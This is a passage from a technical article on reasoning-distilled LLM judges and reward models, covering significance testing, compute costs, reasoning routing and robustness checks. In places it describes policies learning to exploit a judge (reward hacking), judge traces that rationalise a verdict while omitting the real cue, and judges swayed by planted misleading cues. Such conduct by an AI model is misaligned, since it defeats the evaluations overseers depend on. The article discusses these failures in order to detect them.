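| Untrained 32B model and verdict-only judge, 9,000 examples | 3.0 | Yes |
| Verdict-only and distilled judges, 9,000 examples | 0.2 | No |
| Verdict-only judge on full data and complete RM-R1 | 0.5 | No |
| RM-R1 without and with distillation before reinforcement learning | 0.6 | No |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking off and on | 10.5 | Yes |

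RewardBench therefore gives no good evidence that the traces improved the 32B judge beyond what verdicts alone achieved.

RM-Bench results are harder to assess because each prompt supplies nine related comparisons. For the 32B judge, the standard error is about 1.3 points if it always gets all nine right or all nine wrong, and about 0.4 if the comparisons are independent. The 1.5-point gain from traces could be chance under the first assumption but not under the second. The 3.7-point gain from the complete recipe is more convincing, though borderline under the first assumption.

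RMB is much larger, with a standard error of roughly half a point, so the gaps of 5.1 and 7.1 points on it are clearly real. Liu and colleagues do not give the size of their pairwise test set. If it is close to the 738 examples in their pointwise set, the 4.8-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors and also very unlikely to be due to chance.

These thresholds treat the two judges as if they had taken different tests. In practice both judge the same pairs, and many pairs are easy or hard for both. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by looking only at the pairs where one judge is right and the other is wrong. If $b$ is the number that only the reasoning judge gets right and $c$ the number that only the other judge gets right, then

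$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 meets the 95% standard. This is McNemar's test.

Jayarao and colleagues report the overlap between the two modes of Qwen3-4B, which makes a worked example possible. On the Safety section, both modes were right on 81.5% of judgments and both were wrong on 9.6%. Only the thinking mode was right on 6.15%, and only the non-thinking mode on 2.70%. Out of 740 pairs, that is about 46 and 20. If the modes were equally good, the 66 disagreements would split roughly 33 to 33, and chance would typically shift the split by about four. The paired test gives

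$$z = \frac{46-20}{\sqrt{66}} = 3.2$$

An unpaired test on the same data gives the 3.45-point gap a standard error of 1.8 points, so $z$ is only 1.9 and the result just misses the standard. With this test, the developer would have dismissed a real improvement.

A paired test requires the verdict on every pair, which most papers don't publish but a developer comparing two judges already has. The verdicts on the two orders of a pair are not independent, so the pair should be the unit of analysis. For measures other than accuracy, the developer can resample the test pairs with replacement a few thousand times and check how often the gap between the judges changes sign. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used this kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, for agreement with human raters, and paired t-tests for the size of rating errors.

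The number of pairs needed depends on how often the judges disagree. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of pairs, a test needs about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap in accuracy, or about 310 for a 5-point gap. If exactly one is right on 30%, as may happen on difficult material, detecting a 5-point gap with the same probability takes about 940 pairs. JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs would then be too few to detect it reliably.

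Comparing a single pair of judges can't account for luck in training. Running the same recipe with a different random seed produces a somewhat different judge, and its score may differ by as much as the gaps in these tables. Verdict-only fine-tuning of a small model takes little enough compute to repeat three or more times. Repeating the distilled run takes more, but if the gap is only a point or two, a second seed will provide more information about the recipe than additional test pairs.

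## What the reasoning costs and when it pays

Generating the teacher's reasoning traces and training the student on them are one-off costs of a reasoning-distilled judge. The finished judge also writes its own reasoning before every verdict, which adds to the cost of each one. The more verdicts a project needs, the more this recurring cost matters relative to the one-off costs.

### Paying for traces and training

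For a commercial model, Laddha and colleagues write the price of $N$ judgments as

$$C = N(\alpha B_{\text{in}} + \beta B)$$

where $B_{\text{in}}$ is the length of the prompt, $B$ is the number of tokens the model writes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the prices per token read and written. The formula works for a trace set too. Suppose a teacher costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, with a 1,500-token prompt and a 1,000-token trace. Each trace then costs 1.3 cents. RM-R1's 8,700 traces would cost about $113 at these illustrative prices, and a set of 164,000 would cost about $2,100. The real bill is likely to be higher, because the developer also pays for traces that fail the filter, and providers usually charge for a closed model's hidden reasoning.

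The training times Liu and colleagues report for distillation and reinforcement learning add up to 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours across all their judge sizes. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $1,600 to $3,040, and reinforcement learning accounts for at least four-fifths of it. Distillation alone would take about four GPU-hours, or about $8, for one pass over 8,700 traces of similar length, if running time scales with the number of examples.

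Verdict-only fine-tuning takes less GPU time per epoch because its targets are shorter, but it still has to process the prompts. With a 1,500-token prompt and a 982-token trace, a reasoning example has 1.65 times as many tokens as a verdict-only one. If the reported ten hours per epoch on eight GPUs is for the reasoning judges, a verdict-only judge would need about 50 GPU-hours per epoch, or 50 to 100 in total. The full reasoning recipe therefore takes roughly 15 times as much GPU time, almost entirely because of reinforcement learning.

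### What longer traces buy

A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a judge with $P$ parameters, a prompt of $L$ tokens and a trace of $T$ tokens, one verdict therefore takes about

$$2P(L+T)$$

operations. The table applies this to the judges that Liu and colleagues trained at three levels of reasoning effort, assuming a 1,500-token prompt. It also includes their 14B judge, which writes only a score. Agreement is with gpt-oss-120b, the teacher.

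| Judge | Tokens written | Operations (trillions) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, low effort | 43 | 24.7 | 79.88 |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 | 27.2 | 85.99 |
| 8B, high effort | 982 | 39.7 | 89.34 |
| 14B, score only | 1 | 42.0 | 87.82 |

Going from low to medium effort adds 157 tokens and 6.1 points of agreement. Going from medium to high adds 781 tokens and 3.4 points, so the gain per extra token is about a ninth as large. The low-effort judge may look worse than it should, because its training set was about a quarter smaller and probably lacked many of the harder examples.

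In RM-R1, Chen and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helped. They trained 14B judges with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and tested each at its training limit. Average accuracy rose with the limit. But a judge can stop well short of its limit, so the test doesn't measure the accuracy gained per token written.

Boizard and colleagues found that their student models' traces were 1.5 to 2 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, so a long trace is not a sign of good reasoning. They tried cutting off long traces to save compute, but the loss of accuracy cancelled the benefit. A developer who wants a judge that uses less compute would do better to train it on shorter traces, as in the medium-effort version, than to cut off the traces of a judge that has learned to write long ones.

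### A smaller judge that reasons or a larger one that doesn't

In the table above, the 8B judge with full reasoning and the 14B judge with none use almost the same amount of computation. Counting two operations per parameter leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Adding attention with Boizard and colleagues' formula brings the totals to about 43 and 44 trillion operations, which are still nearly equal.

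The 8B judge's agreement with the teacher is 1.5 points higher than the 14B judge's on 738 examples. Its parameters also take up less memory, about 16 GB compared with 28 GB.

The tie depends on the length of the prompt. A small judge with $P_s$ parameters uses the same computation as a larger score-only judge with $P_l$ parameters when its trace has

$$T = L\left(\frac{P_l}{P_s}-1\right)$$

tokens. For 8B and 14B judges, that is three-quarters of the prompt's length. With a 982-token trace:

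| Prompt length | 8B with reasoning (trillions) | 14B, score only (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 23.7 | 14.0 |
| 1,500 tokens | 39.7 | 42.0 |
| 4,000 tokens | 79.7 | 112.0 |

Reasoning increases compute by a larger proportion when judging short chat replies than when judging long documents or programs. Published estimates of the increase differ so much because they count different tokens. The 1.8-fold figure from the Qwen3 study includes the prompt, while ratios of 5 or 10 usually count only the tokens the judge writes.

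A rubric can also help a large judge that doesn't reason. When Liu and colleagues gave the 14B judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each request, its agreement rose from 87.82 to 89.72, just above the 8B reasoning judge's. The same rubric works for every answer to a request, so judging eight answers requires generating only one. However, policies trained with this judge still learned to exploit it.

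### "Scale or Reason?"

Boizard and colleagues studied the same choice on tasks other than judging, using Qwen2.5 students from 0.5B to 14B parameters and 1.3 million general prompts. The table shows the students' average accuracy. "Ordinary" students are those trained without the teacher's reasoning.

| Task | 3B reasoning | 7B ordinary | 7B reasoning | 14B ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | 75.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 | 82.3 |
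| General, open-ended | 64.7 | 56.4 | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 70.9 | 63.9 | 85.7 | 76.2 |
| Maths, open-ended | 55.4 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 53.6 |

A reasoning student usually beat an ordinary one about twice its size, but its outputs were roughly 7 to 15 times as long as those of an ordinary model of the same size. At equal compute, the ordinary models were at or near the best accuracy in most settings. Reasoning students matched them only on open-ended tasks, most clearly from 7B upwards. On general multiple-choice tasks, the ordinary 7B student used a fifth of the training compute of the 3B reasoning student and did about as well.

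I'm wary of taking these results as support for a larger ordinary judge, even though a pairwise verdict is a multiple-choice answer with two options. A typical multiple-choice question is short, while a judge has to read a request and two full answers. By the formula above, a 3B model matches the computation of an ordinary 7B model after writing 133 tokens of reasoning about a 100-token question, but it could write 2,000 tokens about a 1,500-token judging prompt before reaching that point.

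The study also suggests a way to cut training costs. Students that trained on ordinary answers first and reasoning traces last got most of the accuracy benefit with traces as only 25 to 50% of the data. When the two were shuffled together, students trained on less than half traces improved at maths but kept their answers short, while those trained on more than half wrote long reasoning nearly every time. A judge developer could try putting traces last for a reasoning judge, or shuffling in a minority of traces for a fast one, though no published work has tested either approach on preference judging.

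Training a small student only on maths traces risks weakening it on general tasks. A 3B student trained on maths traces scored 48.6 on general open-ended tasks, compared with 59.8 for one trained on ordinary answers to the same problems. At 14B the gap was 1.6 points.

### Why reasoning takes longer than the arithmetic suggests

Two judges that do the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time. A GPU processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but a judge generates its reasoning trace one token at a time, and the GPU must read all the model's parameters from memory for each new token.

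An 8B model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 16 GB, and an 80 GB A100 can read about 2,000 GB per second from memory. Generating each token therefore takes at least 8 milliseconds, and a 982-token trace takes about 8 seconds. The 14B score-only judge can read its 1,500-token prompt and give a verdict in about 0.3 seconds if the GPU runs at half its peak speed. An agent that needs a verdict after each of 20 steps would spend 160 seconds waiting for the reasoning judge, compared with 6 seconds for the score-only judge.

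Running many judgments together increases throughput, because the GPU can fetch the parameters once and use them for a token in each judgment. The GPU time per verdict then comes closer to the estimate from the operation count. Each verdict still takes at least 8 seconds, which hardly matters when a developer is scoring a dataset overnight.

### Hosting the judge while a policy trains

When a judge supplies the reward for training a policy, running the judge can take more compute than building it. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100s to train each policy and another 32 to host the reasoning judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 GPU-hours, 2.5 to 5 times as many as were needed to train it. The developer has to spend this compute again for every new policy.

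Pairwise judging takes far more compute because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size. The sixfold slowdown Liu and colleagues saw would stretch a 120-hour run to 30 days, and the team did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

Comparing each answer in a group of eight with one shared reference answer would reduce the count to eight calls. The reference would have to be about as good as the policy's own answers, since a group provides no signal if its answers all win or all lose.

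### Which pairs need reasoning

*Reasoning Is Not Free* compares Qwen3 models at 1.7B, 4B and 8B with reasoning on and off, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most per token in maths and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the judge worse.

Three of the paper's examples show why. In one maths pair, the correct choice depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 in that range, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, which makes eight. The reasoning judge did this calculation and found that answer B's count was too low. Without reasoning, the judge chose B because its explanation was more detailed.

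In another pair, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly with and without reasoning, so the reasoning only added computation. The third pair contained answers to a medical question about testing sensation. The judge chose correctly without reasoning, but with reasoning it focused on side issues, such as whether an answer had fully explained the choice of tuning fork, and picked the wrong answer.

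SLMJury appears to contradict the result for maths. Laddha and colleagues tested 13 small models with a limit of either 10 tokens, for a quick verdict, or 8,192, for reasoning. Eight models did better with quick verdicts on maths, while eight did better with reasoning on general tasks. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% with quick verdicts and 94.6% with reasoning.

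Much of the conflict comes from the task, since SLMJury tests whether judges can assess correctness rather than preference, and it gives them the reference answer. The quick prompt also told the judges to look only at the final answer, the benchmark's only criterion for correctness. A judge that reasoned through the steps could mark a solution wrong for a flaw that the benchmark ignored. None of this applies to a preference judge comparing two answers without a reference.

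SLMJury's overall averages for Qwen3 also show the benefit of reasoning shrinking and then reversing as the models get larger:

| Qwen3 judge | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| 1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| 8B | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |

### Routing pairs to reasoning

If only some pairs need reasoning, a developer can train a router to find them. The method in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, called RACER, works as follows:

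1. The judge decides each of 40,000 labelled pairs twice, with reasoning on and off. The developer records whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, processes the request and the two answers.
3. A small neural network learns from these numbers to predict whether to switch reasoning on, aiming for the highest accuracy within an average token budget.

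The budget works through a price on tokens, $\lambda$, which rises during training whenever the router overspends. In effect, the router should choose reasoning when

$$\text{gain in the chance of a correct verdict} > \lambda \times \text{extra cost}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.05 and reasoning uses three extra units of compute, where one unit is the compute used by a judgment without reasoning. Reasoning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 0.15. A pair where the chance rises from 0.60 to 0.90 meets this threshold, but one where it rises from 0.90 to 0.93 does not.

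To handle requests that differ from its training data, RACER also gives more weight to pairs with poor results. At the setting used for the benchmark tests, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one. RACER can also give more weight to pairs that need many reasoning tokens, which helps it stay within budget, but the benchmark tests did not use this option. In a separate test where the new pairs needed relatively more reasoning tokens, it kept the router within budget but reduced accuracy.

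The clearest results come from two 8B judges, ordinary Llama 3.1 without reasoning and the Llama model distilled from R1 with it. The random router turns on reasoning as often as RACER but chooses the response pairs at random.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3 | 1.00 |
| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4 | 2.05 |
| Random, same reasoning rate | 73.0 | 2.44 |
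| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9 | 2.89 |
| Random, same reasoning rate | 76.1 | 3.15 |
| Always reason | 79.9 | 4.12 |

With half the tokens, RACER gets 96% of the gain from always reasoning. With 70% of the tokens, it does better than always reasoning, because it skips reasoning on some pairs where reasoning hurts. It also uses fewer tokens than random routing at the same reasoning rate, so it must be selecting pairs that need shorter traces.

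The router's design matters less. With Qwen3 judges and a budget of 4, RACER beat the best earlier router by 0.6 to 1.1 points. For the 4B judge, a simple router that looks up similar past pairs scored 84.1 at a cost of 2.5, compared with RACER's 85.8 at 3.4. The paper does not test the even simpler rule of reasoning on maths and code and answering everything else directly. Prompting the model to judge whether it needed to reason was useless, because its answer was almost always yes.

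These figures leave out the router. The benchmark version uses a 4B embedding model, which needs about 12 trillion operations to process 1,500 tokens. Suppose an 8B judge writes 200 tokens without reasoning and 800 with it. Skipping the reasoning saves 9.6 trillion operations, less than the router uses on every pair. Routing would still cut the waiting time, because the embedding model processes its input tokens in parallel. To save computation as well, the developer needs a much smaller embedding model, such as the roughly 0.6B-parameter one in the paper's ablations.

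A distilled judge may be poor at giving verdicts without reasoning first, so the developer may also have to host a verdict-only judge and route between the two.

### Keeping the benefit without writing the reasoning

Another option is to let only the teacher reason. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, did this for judges of generated images. Their 27B teacher reasons about an image and then assigns a probability to each possible score. The 9B student sees the same image and learns to predict those probabilities immediately, by minimising

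$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_T(s \mid x, \rho)\,\|\,q_S(s \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\rho$ is the teacher's reasoning, $s$ is the score, and $q_T$ and $q_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The student never sees $\rho$.

If the teacher reaches different scores on different attempts, the student minimizes its loss by predicting the average of the teacher's distributions. Suppose two traces lead the teacher to a 4 and a third leads it to a 2. The best prediction is two-thirds on 4 and one-third on 2, which gives an expected score of 3.33. The student's prediction for one token can then capture uncertainty that no single trace would show.

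The table gives the share of image pairs on which each 9B judge agreed with human preferences. The 27B teacher scored 89.6%.

| Training of the 9B judge | Tokens written | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human scores | 1 | 74.6 |
| On-policy distillation | about 750 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with direct score supervision | about 750 | 84.0 |
| Distilling the teacher's score probabilities | 1 | 88.6 |

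The student that wrote no reasoning beat the ones that wrote 750 tokens of it. It isn't clear how much the teacher's reasoning contributed, because Jin and colleagues did not train a student on score probabilities from a 27B model that didn't reason. The result also may not hold for text. A model may be able to recognise a badly drawn hand without writing any reasoning, but checking a proof takes a series of steps, and a 9B model can do few of them before its first token. The method is well worth trying for chat and style preferences.

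A scalar reward model can also learn more from a teacher than which answer won. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, trained a 3B scalar model on 10,000 requests with three additions to the usual labels:

- The student learns how much better one answer is. Its loss is the squared difference between its own score gap and the teacher's.
- The teacher minimally corrects rejected answers, so that the two answers in a pair differ only where it matters. For a question about the last element of a Python list, it changes `L[0]` to `L[-1]` and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
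- The student keeps practising next-word prediction on the teacher's answers, which helps it retain its knowledge of language.

| Training, added step by step | RewardBench, GPT-4o teacher | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels only | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| With score gaps | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| With corrected answers | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| With next-word prediction | 79.5 | 80.2 |

The gain of 8 to 9 points requires no extra compute per verdict. But style still easily misleads the student. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer looks better, it scored 32.2 and 34.6, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Using human-labelled pairs raised this only to about 41, while the 7B RM-R1 judge scored 59.7. Neither teacher wrote long reasoning (Qwen3-14B had its thinking mode off), so these results show the value of richer labels, not of reasoning the student has learned.

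Even smaller judges are possible. Pan's *Tiny Reward Models* used encoders with as few as 400 million parameters. Encoders read a whole text at once and cannot write a trace. These judges rivalled models over 175 times their size on RewardBench's reasoning and safety tasks, but conversational preferences remained difficult. A 400-million-parameter judge would need about 1.2 trillion operations for a 1,500-token input, a thirtieth of what the 8B reasoning judge uses. A model this small probably isn't working through the maths, so it may be detecting surface signs of a wrong answer. It could serve as a first filter on a narrow task, but a policy trained against it might quickly learn to avoid those signs.

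### The break-even volume

Whether to build a judge depends on how many verdicts are needed. At the illustrative prices above, a verdict from the teacher costs 1.3 cents, the same as a trace. If an A100 generates 2,500 tokens per second when batching judgments, a 982-token verdict from the 8B judge costs about 0.02 cents.

A project that distils 8,700 traces without reinforcement learning would spend about $120 on traces and GPU time, and recover it after roughly 9,500 verdicts. The full recipe, with 164,000 traces and reinforcement learning, would cost $3,700 to $5,200 and take 290,000 to 400,000 verdicts to recover. One pass of policy training can use that many verdicts, but an evaluation of a few thousand pairs is too small to recover the cost. These figures exclude staff time, which will often cost more than the GPUs.

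Once the judge is trained, reasoning adds little cost and is well worth using for work that can wait, such as filtering a dataset or comparing two models overnight. In the pairwise tests by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning 8B judge made 48 fewer errors per 1,000 pairs than the verdict-only one. Writing 982-token traces for 1,000 judgments would cost about 22 cents, or half a cent per error avoided. When a user is waiting, the 8-second delay matters more than the cost.

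## Checking the judge beyond benchmark accuracy

High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge will be reliable in use. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) added misleading cues to answers and found that even accurate judges could be swayed by them. Fine-tuned judges that write their verdicts were more easily swayed than general-purpose models, so a newly distilled judge needs further checks. It makes sense to start with checks that need only unlabelled pairs and finish with those that need a training run.

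### Swapping the answers

The cheapest check is to judge every pair in both orders and count how often the verdict changes. If $p$ is the judge's accuracy averaged over the two orders and $f$ is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes, then

$$\text{share right in both orders} = p - \frac{f}{2}$$

because a judge that changes its verdict is right in exactly one of the two orders. Suppose a judge gets 600 of 1,000 pairs right in both orders. On the other 400 it can't tell the answers apart and picks whichever comes first, so it is right once and wrong once on each. In total, 1,600 of its 2,000 verdicts are correct. Its accuracy is 80%, but it can identify the better answer on only 60% of the pairs.

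Jayarao and colleagues ran this check on a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items. Qwen3-4B kept its verdict 83.4% of the time with thinking off and 91.3% with thinking on. Its accuracy was 79.1% and 89.7% in those modes, so the formula implies that it was right in both orders on about 71% and 85% of pairs. Thinking therefore helps more by this stricter standard than by average accuracy.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a larger consistency test that needs no labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to the task of scoring several answers from one policy. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts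 were inconsistent.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.0% | 68.7% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 51.5% | 75.7% |
| M-Prometheus-3B | 24.5% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.9% | 81.5% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 36.9% | 64.3% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | 21.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |

JudgeLRM-3B, trained by reinforcement learning alone, was barely more consistent than its base model on easy pairs and less consistent on hard ones. M-Prometheus-3B, a multilingual judge fine-tuned from the same base on 480,000 examples of scoring and comparison, was far more consistent on both. Sage allows ties, so a judge choosing at random among A, B and a tie would be inconsistent on 67% of pairs. JudgeLRM-3B's inconsistency rate of 75.7% is higher, which suggests that it often chooses an answer by its position.

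Feng and colleagues attribute JudgeLRM's weakness to biases in its training data. JudgeLRM's reward also has no term for consistency between the two orders. The two families of judges differ in both data and training method, so these results can't show that fine-tuning produces more consistent judges than reinforcement learning does.

Sage also checks for contradictions across pairs, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It counts how many of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to give a coherent ranking. On hard questions, the average was 11.5 for JudgeLRM-3B and 7.7 for M-Prometheus-3B. A judge with many contradictions is a poor choice for picking the best of several answers.

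One remedy is to have the judge write a single rubric for each question and reuse it for every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1% in Feng and colleagues' tests. Another is to judge each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie, but this doubles the number of judgments. Some inconsistency on close pairs is expected. When different people judged the two orders of the same pair, they disagreed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

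### Adding irrelevant information

A judge that always prefers the longer answer would pass the swap test perfectly, so the next check is to change something that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. Jayarao and colleagues did this in several ways, such as telling the judge that 90% of people preferred one answer or that one assistant volunteered at an animal shelter. To test the effect of length, they had a model make the wrong answer longer. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B kept its verdict.

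| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority opinion | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Claimed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Claimed demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer wrong answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Changes to length did the most damage, whether thinking was on or off. On Chat Hard pairs, making the wrong answer longer changed 28% of verdicts even with thinking on. Thinking improved every average but not every category, though the paper calls the improvement consistent. For example, on Chat Hard pairs with a claimed author, the judge kept its verdict 85.7% of the time with thinking off and 83.7% with it on.

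These results come from a model that had not been trained as a judge. A developer should run the same tests on the student before and after distillation, because training can add new biases. It also helps to record whether each changed verdict went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, because both lower consistency equally.

### Looking for shortcuts

The most serious shortcuts are specific to the training data, so a standard list of biases may miss them. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an example in judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. The creators of one benchmark had inserted errors into 311 runs of an agent called ALFAgent. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning was therefore 99.7% accurate, even though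 it ignores what the reasoning says.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B on the benchmark's labels. Both scored between 99.7% and 100% on held-out tasks, while a prompted GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. They then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error and left the error itself unchanged. The fine-tuned 1.5B judges lost 98 to 99 points and the fine-tuned 8B judges lost 31 to 36. The prompted judges lost at most 9 points, and Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 before fine-tuning.

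The fall in accuracy showed that the fine-tuned judges depended on the cue. Few of their answers moved to the new last step, so a test that only measured how often judges followed the cue would have missed this dependence.

Their judges learned from labels and did a different task, but a reasoning-distilled preference judge could fail in the same way, for example by relying on a marker like the one in the Skywork data. Xu and Gao's tests adapt easily to preference pairs:

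1. Screen the labels with a simple classifier, as when selecting pairs for distillation, but also try giving it the two answers without the request.
2. Change the cue without changing which answer is better, and measure how much accuracy the judge loses. Make a similar but harmless edit as a control.
3. Measure the judge's accuracy on the pairs that the simple classifier gets wrong.
4. Recalculate the overall score with different weights for each type of pair, to see whether the ranking of judges depends on the mix.

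The third test can separate judges with the same overall accuracy. Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and two judges each score 85%. One gets 690 of those 700 right but only 160 of the other 300, which is 53%, close to guessing. The other gets 595 and 255 right, so it is 85% accurate on both groups. Only the second would be safe to use on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

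### Testing whether the reasoning causes the verdict

Developers can learn why a judge chose an answer from its trace only if the trace influenced that choice. A distilled judge could choose an answer as soon as it reads the pair, then write reasoning in the teacher's style that matches the answer. *C2-Faith* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't rule this out.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested how verdicts and justifications affect each other in a fact-checking task, using a masked diffusion model, a language model that can fill gaps in a text in any order. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict and had the model write the justification, 44% of the justifications contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. Most of the others supported the wrong verdict with faulty logic (37%) or invented facts (13%). The researchers then gave the model these flawed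 justifications and had it fill in only the verdict. Its accuracy was lower than the 97.1% it reached with sound justifications, so the reasoning did affect the verdict.

Ordinary judges write from left to right, which makes the second kind of test easy to run. The developer edits a finished trace, removes any sentence that names the winner, and lets the judge write only the verdict. Three edits are useful:

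- **Cut the trace short.** If the verdict is nearly always the same after one sentence as after the full trace, the rest of the reasoning contributes little.
- **Reverse the decisive claim.** On the Schrödinger's cat pair, "B names the wrong concept" becomes "A names the wrong concept". A judge that uses its reasoning should switch from A to B.
- **Paraphrase the decisive claim.** The verdict should stay the same.

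If reversing the claim changes 80% of verdicts and paraphrasing it changes 3%, the judge's verdicts depend on the content of its reasoning. If reversing it changes only 10%, the trace has little effect on the verdicts.

These edits can't show whether the trace leaves something out. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes testing for omissions by changing a cue unrelated to quality and comparing the verdict and explanation before and after. Suppose a judge switches to answer B when the prompt attributes B to a famous model, but its trace still discusses only accuracy and clarity. The trace omits the real reason for the switch. Such a judge may still be accurate enough to filter data, but its traces should not be used as a record of why it made a decision.

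### Trying an unfamiliar task

A judge may also have learned a standard that works only on requests like those in its training data. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 842 requests with detailed instructions, including long conversations and system prompts (standing instructions from the developer of an application). For each request, one model wrote several answers, and people or scripts checked each answer against every requirement. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

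The judges ranked the answers. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with the correct order, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random ranking.

| Judge | Type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | 0.513 |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted reasoning model | 0.178 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar reward model | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 0.129 |
| RRM-32B | Trained reasoning judge | 0.072 |
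| RM-R1, 32B, from R1-Distill | Trained reasoning judge | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 0.048 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | Trained judge | 0.020 |

The RM-R1 judge that led the 2025 tables on RM-Bench did little better than random here. Its correlation was 0.052, which means it put about 53% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. On requests with system prompts, its correlation was slightly negative.

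Wen and colleagues conclude that trained judges generalise poorly. The comparison with Qwen3-32B overstates the problem, because RM-R1 starts from the older Qwen2.5 family, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored no better than RM-R1 despite being more than twice as large. The result for QwQ-32B is stronger evidence, because this general reasoning model is also from the Qwen2.5 generation and scored more than three times as high as RM-R1 without any judge training. Training on ordinary preference pairs may teach a judge to weigh overall quality even when the task is to check each instruction.

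When Qwen3-32B used a list of the requirements and checked them one by one, its correlation rose from 0.129 to 0.285. Even Qwen3-8B reached 0.230 with the list, while people reached 0.755 on this version of the task. Turning thinking off lowered Qwen3-32B's correlation only slightly, to 0.106 without the list and 0.253 with it. For requests with many explicit instructions, a checklist may therefore help more than longer reasoning.

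Before using a judge on a new kind of request, a developer should collect a few hundred labelled pairs of that kind and test the student on them both before and after distillation. If distillation raised accuracy on familiar requests but lowered it on the new ones, the training traces need more variety.

### Favouring the teacher's relatives

A judge may also favour models that learned from its own teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which a judge inflates its scores for a model because the judge is related to the source of that model's training data. The judge and the data source may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or both may belong to the same family.

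Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 requests. They fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting students against each other.

Their leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. The same calculation for Gemini and its student also gives 20%, so the leakage score is 20%.

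For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. Every large score involved Gemini, so the effect may be less general than the paper suggests. The score shows only that two judges disagree in the expected direction. Determining which of them is biased requires an outside standard, such as human preferences.

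Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the source of the training data:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is the closest to a distilled judge, but the learning ran in the opposite direction. The source of the data had learned from the judge, whereas a distilled judge learns from a teacher that may also be the source of other models' data. The result shows that a preference can persist through an intermediate model, so a distilled judge could plausibly inherit its teacher's preferences, though Li and colleagues did not test this directly.

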